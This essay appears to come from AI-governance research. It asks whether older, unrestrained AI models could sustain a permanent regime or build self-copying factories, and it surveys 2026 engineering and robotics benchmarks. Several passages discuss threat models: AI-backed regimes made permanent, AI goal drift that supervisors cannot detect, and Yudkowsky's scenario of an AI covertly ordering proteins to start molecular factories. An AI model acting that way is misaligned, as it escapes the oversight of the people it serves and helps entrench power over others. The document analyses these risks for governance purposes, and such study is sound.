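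On one view, human-level, obedient AI and control of armed force are enough to make a regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the regime doesn't have to be perfectly stable from the start, because it can use its first decades to reduce its risk of collapse. Suppose that risk is 1 percent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The regime then has an 82 percent chance of never collapsing. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the regime's chance of lasting 500 years would be less than 1 percent.

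Rulers might make the early investments in stability for selfish reasons. If AI sped up technology and politics, a single lifetime could contain as many upheavals as several centuries do now, and a ruler who wanted to stay in power for life would need a much more stable regime than past dictators had. Once a regime was that stable, making it last another thousand years might take fairly little extra effort.

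The opposing view is that permanence also requires proof that the AI's goals won't change, which an aging model can't provide. Testing the model for a few decades can't show that the yearly risk of such a change is as low as one in millions, especially if all the copies share a flaw that only a rare situation would reveal. Finnveden and colleagues hope that future tools will let supervisors read an AI's thoughts directly. Developing those tools takes design capability, and a regime with only an older model would have to invent them itself or copy them from abroad.

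The regime would also have to withstand rivals whose AI keeps improving. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI guard may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, so they think the regime might have to have cutting-edge AI or prohibit all AI better than its own. They are most uncertain about hacking, because one successful attack could do more damage where a single system runs everything.

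Keeping an AI's goals stable conflicts with keeping up with rivals. The easiest way to keep the goals stable is to stop changing the AI, but a regime that does this can easily fall behind. If it updates the AI to keep up, each update risks putting a disloyal system in charge.

A regime that rules the whole world can escape the conflict by banning progress everywhere. An older model might then be enough indefinitely, if it is close to human level and its goals are stable, because nobody would have a better one. The regime would still need some surveillance to stop people from building better AI, but it would have the resources for that.

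A regime that rules one country has no such escape. With a loyal army and an older AI model, it might last for decades, and its own citizens might never be able to remove it. How long it lasted after that would depend largely on what its neighbors were able and willing to do. It would become permanent only if it conquered or outgrew them, which would take a far larger economy or much better weapons, or if they kept an agreement to stop developing AI while the regime broke it.

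## What an older model could and could not supply

How much an older unrestrained model could do depends first of all on when newer models began to refuse.

### When restraint begins

Making new models refuse to work on irreversible projects could have very different effects if the policy began a few years later. If it applied to every model released from the end of 2026, the best unrestrained models would date from 2026, and they can't yet run a mine or a building site. If developers waited to impose it until AI could do all human work, a model released before the restriction might be able to run a whole economy.

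The gap between the frontier and any fixed model also keeps growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, grows more than 30-fold a year. It probably grew about ten million-fold in the four years from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate that better software alone could eventually add another factor of 10^13, which is nearly two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. However, effective compute measures what goes into a model and is a weak guide to which projects the model could carry out.

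In robotics, a cutoff in July 2026 would have left a much clumsier model than a cutoff in November. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on real robot arms and found that performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. The doubling trend covers only four months, and scores can't keep doubling for long on a test with a maximum.

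A cutoff wouldn't permanently cap the ability of unrestrained AI, either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $400,000 five years later. Someone with enough chips and knowledge of the methods could then train an unrestrained model better than the old one.

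### Engineering on paper

The leading models of late 2026 can do some professional engineering design, but not reliably. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, tested 14 models on 85 jobs of the kind that engineering firms charge for. One job was to route cables, pipes and sprinklers through a hall with 128 equipment cabinets without any collisions. Each job came with an average of about 61 files, some of them out of date or irrelevant. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average score of 50.6 percent.

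Most of the older model's designs were nearly right. On the tasks that also tested how economical a design was, its designs met 91 percent of the requirements on average, but only 41 percent of them met every requirement for safety and feasibility. An engineer could probably repair many of the others. A self-copying factory on the Moon would have no engineer nearby, and a single part it couldn't make might stop the copying.

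Older models did far worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, scored 14 percent, and four open-weight models from 2025 scored below 7 percent. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so these models are the most likely to remain available without restraints. For now, an owner relying on one from 2025 would get very little engineering work from it.

Models are much better at problems with a definite answer than at research. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts corrected errors in leading physics tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol could solve more than 90 percent of the corrected problems within four attempts. Inventing a lunar factory would be a very long research project, and Sous (2026), a co-author of the physics-test paper, writes in *Is Physics Dead?* that in research projects the models still drift, forget what they have already established and often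 can't find the next useful step.

Scores on tests that mix fields are harder to interpret. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a test that includes chip design, hardware design and materials science, as well as law and finance. The best model scores only 12 percent overall, but that score doesn't show how well it designs chips.

### Eyes and hands

General-purpose models can now control robots directly, without training for the particular robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5 percent of the time on RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks, compared with 19.3 percent for the best of 40 specialized robot controllers.

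Robots succeed less often outside the laboratory. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models and five specialized ones at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Evaluators devised tasks using the objects at each site and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The robots completed 30.7 percent of the tasks rated 4 or lower and 0.4 percent of those rated 9 or 10. No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any task category.

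GPT-6 Astra's trouble with robot tasks is mostly in handling objects. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's individual actions on 12 sets of these tasks. Only 0.2 percent of its failures came from acting on an object other than the one it was targeting. More often, it failed to grasp the object or line it up. The model later recovered from 58 percent of failed actions, which is encouraging for factory work, where a dropped part usually does no harm.

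More complicated robots are harder to control. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed none of 25 realistic tasks in simulation. On an easier set, success rates were lower for robots with more joints, which suggests that humanoid robots would be hard to control because they have so many.

Factories are easier for robots because the same task repeats. Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts at its car factory for a full eight-hour shift, and their success rate rose from 90.2 percent in March 2026 to 98 percent in July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). By contrast, the robot company Figure says its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

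Even a 98 percent success rate per step is low for a long job. At that rate, a robot would get through a 100-step repair without a failed step only 13 percent of the time. If it also recovered from 58 percent of its failures, as GPT-6 Astra did, it would complete the repair 43 percent of the time.

There are also still few robots. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Binder's automated economy has 20 million robots by about its fourth year.

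Weak visual perception adds to these problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

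People who run a mine or a workshop check things by eye all day, and a camera that misses a crack once in fifty inspections could be dangerous. Sensors can do some of this checking, for example by measuring a crack with ultrasound. A factory designed around such sensors would need less from the model, but somebody would have to design the factory.

### Learning from published work

An owner limited to a weaker model can compensate by using designs others have published, running more attempts and simulations, or taking more time.

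Published work seems to help the most. In the same robot study by Nguyen and colleagues, specialized models trained on 100 human demonstrations of each task did far better than models facing new tasks, although the tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The best specialized models succeeded 82 to 94 percent of the time on three kinds of robot arm. On a humanoid robot, the same number of demonstrations produced no successes, so a model can also be too weak to benefit from demonstrations.

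A strong model can supply training data for a weaker one. Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label thousands of robot actions, then trained a much smaller open model on the labels. The small model's accuracy at identifying why an action had failed rose from 33 to 74 percent, close to GPT-6 Astra's. If a restrained frontier model publishes a great deal of ordinary engineering work, someone could train an unrestrained model on it in much the same way.

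Better software around a model helps too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an open-weight model that scored 31.4 on RoboDojo with newer control software, compared with 29.0 for GPT-6 Astra with an earlier version. The researchers evaluated the open-weight model themselves, and GPT-6 Astra would presumably also gain from newer software. But the owner of an old model can keep adding tools that other people write, so the same model may become more useful over time.

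Published work can't help with what nobody has done yet, and it often leaves out tacit knowledge. Its value to the owner of an older model therefore depends largely on what frontier systems and human engineers build and describe.

### More attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

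A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs 14 tries to have the same chance of at least one success as a model that succeeds half the time has in a single try. At 0.4 percent, the success rate on the hardest robot tasks, it would need 173. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that repeated tries help most when the success rate per try is neither tiny nor close to 100 percent.

Real tries aren't independent, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solves problems from a mathematics test 27 percent of the time on average. Ten tries solve 61 percent of the problems, compared with the 96 percent expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

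Someone also has to recognize the right answer. With enough tries, the same model produces a correct answer to 98 percent of the problems, but its most common answer is right only about 43 percent of the time. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost perfectly, but an engineer usually has to test a design with either a simulation, which is cheap but sometimes wrong, or a prototype, which is slow and expensive.

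Iyengar's formula for this choice shows how industry can make up for poor design. Suppose a simulation approves a share τ of the designs that would work and a share f of those that wouldn't. The share of approved designs that really work is then

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The table assumes a fairly good simulation that approves 90 percent of working designs and 5 percent of bad ones.

| Chance that a design works | Share of approved designs that work | Prototypes to build, on average, before one works |
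|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | about 560 |

The weaker designer needs a better simulation or more prototypes, because running the same simulation a million more times doesn't change these figures. An owner with a large automated industry could easily build 560 trial motors, and perhaps seven lunar seed factories, but building 560 seed factories would be a huge project in itself.

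Checking a result can be hard. In 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its automated chemistry laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders without much trouble, but the software had misread some of the measurements.

Switching to a different weak model is of limited help. Iyengar finds that two models from different companies tend to get stuck on the same problems. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that when at least five models failed a visual task, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of eight models solved 16 percent of the 2,876 visual items, even with three tries each.

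### More time

Extra time lets a model reason for longer before it acts. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested six models on simulated robot tasks at three levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort generally helped, but unevenly and at extra cost. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning for longer may only make it more confident in the mistake.

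Spending more doesn't guarantee better engineering. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the eight most expensive combinations of model and software cost $27 to $54 per job, and all scored lower than Claude Opus 5.5 did for $17. But these runs lasted about an hour on average, so they are weak evidence of what a patient owner could achieve in ten years. If models lose track of a project within a week, as Sous describes, ten years will help only an owner who can break the work into short pieces and check each one.

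Slow work also gives rivals with better models time to catch up, as in the race to build a Dyson swarm.

### Building with molecules

The strongest argument for design capability is that a superintelligent AI might need hardly any industry. The argument relies on molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines put molecules together in exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He calculated that such systems could assemble a 1-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about three hours) and double their own productive equipment in the same time. At that rate, one kilogram of machines would become a million tonnes in three and a half days, if there were enough energy and raw materials.

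The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a very cheap way to start such a project in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI e-mails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular factory, which builds better machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. If this is possible, people monitoring factories and launch sites would miss the project. Its success would depend on the design, so an older model would be no use unless someone gave it the design.

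Living things show that part of this works. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are molecular machines that follow instructions, and fruit flies can double their numbers within days without a supply chain. But cells work in water with a limited range of materials, so they are much weaker evidence for the stiff, diamond-like machinery in *Nanosystems*.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that the machinery was impossible. He said a molecular robot's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that enzymes already guide reactions without them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate such systems would be. Drexler's point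 about enzymes seems right, but nobody has built the kind of factory he described.

A second objection is that experiments take time. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to work out most of the chemistry by thought and simulation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives this view some support because it replaced a great deal of laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had measured over several decades, and no comparable collection exists for molecular factories.

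Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also places atomically precise manufacturing last among three phases of physical growth, after AI first directs human workers and then runs machines that copy themselves. On that view, a large industry helps to develop the molecular machines, whereas in Yudkowsky's account they appear before the industry does.

### What more intelligence can buy

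In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra output more intelligence would bring, as economists do for another worker or machine. Several things limit the benefit: cells take time to grow, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws restrict some work. Some systems are also so chaotic that a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.

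Amodei still expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing better experiments, and to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

Much of the disagreement is about how many experiments a project needs. Suppose a team needs 20 rounds of testing, and each round takes a month of thinking and a month in the laboratory. The project would take 40 months. An AI that thought instantly would cut that to 20 months. An AI that also learned enough from each test to need only 5 rounds would finish in 5 months. Yudkowsky expects very few rounds, while Amodei expects many to remain, at least at first.

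There is no good way to determine the number for a technology that nobody has built. The history of the centrifuge suggests that a better designer can sometimes greatly reduce the industry a project needs. But current evidence gives little reason to expect that a few mail-order proteins could produce a molecular factory, and good reason to expect that even a brilliant designer would have to test one many times. Even under Amodei's more modest prediction, in which frontier AI makes ten years' progress in one, an older model that can only apply what it already knows would soon be working with designs that are far out of date.

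### The cases compared

The next table lists what each project needs. It includes molecular manufacturing because that technology, if it worked, would change most of the other rows.

| Case | Seed needed | Binding constraint | Capability threshold | What frontier AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A reactor or enrichment plant | Fissile material and people who can run the plant | Good young physicists for the design, experienced engineers for the plant | Perhaps a smaller plant |
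| Automated economy | Some existing industry and a supply of chips | Labor, then the time factories take to multiply | Human level in mining, construction, manufacturing and energy | Faster doubling |
| Lunar factory | About 100 tonnes, or 10 to 30 Starship launches | Design of a factory that needs almost nothing from Earth | Beyond anything human engineers have achieved | The design |
| Probe to another star | A replicator and a launcher | Design, plus energy if the probe is fast | As for the lunar factory, plus years of repairs and adaptation without help | A lighter replicator, better brakes |
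| Dyson swarm | One 100-tonne factory | Design, then the time for about 60 doublings | Similar to the lunar factory | Faster doubling and a better chance in a race |
| Regime that lasts decades | Control of a state | Loyal armed force | Already met for reading messages, human level for replacing police | Little, unless foreign rivals have it |
| Permanent regime | Dominance over every rival | Rivals, and proof that the AI's goals won't change | Human level with reliably stable goals | Ability to keep up with rivals, tools for checking goals |
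| Molecular manufacturing | A laboratory and some proteins, if Yudkowsky is right | Design and experiments | Probably far above human level, if it is possible at all | Nearly everything |

Whether an older model is enough depends on its date and on what others have already worked out. The table below uses four possible answers: the model is too weak, it is enough for an owner who already has the resources, it is blocked because it can't create the resources, or it is slower because it has to build them up first. A blueprint is a complete design that someone has shown to work.

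| Case | Model of late 2026 | Model that can do all human work | The same model with a blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Blocked | Slower | Slower |
| Automated economy | Too weak | Slower | Slower, but with less delay |
| Lunar factory | Too weak | Probably too weak | Enough with rockets, otherwise slower |
| Probe to another star | Too weak | Too weak | Enough for a slow launch with rockets, slower for a fast one |
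| Dyson swarm | Too weak | Probably too weak | Slower |
| Regime that lasts decades | Enough for a ruler with loyal police, otherwise blocked | Enough for a ruler with an army, otherwise blocked | No change |
| Permanent regime | Too weak | Too weak unless nobody has better AI | Blocked while rivals keep improving |
| Molecular manufacturing | Too weak | Probably too weak | Enough |

The entries for the lunar factory and the Dyson swarm list an older model as only "probably" too weak because many human-level AI workers might invent the factory together, given enough prototypes and time. The blueprint for the permanent regime would be a proven way to keep an AI's goals fixed.

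A working blueprint changes the requirements of the space projects the most, because an older model then has to adapt a factory design rather than invent one. Rockets, energy or time become the scarce input, and a government that had relied on the difficulty of the design would have to monitor launch sites instead.

Most of the design for an irreversible project, such as a self-copying probe, could come from people who didn't want one. A frontier model that refused to design the probe might still help a mining company with robots, a chipmaker with a smaller plant and a space agency with a lunar refinery. Someone would still have to make the parts work together, and the last few percent might be the hardest, but an older model would have much less left to invent.
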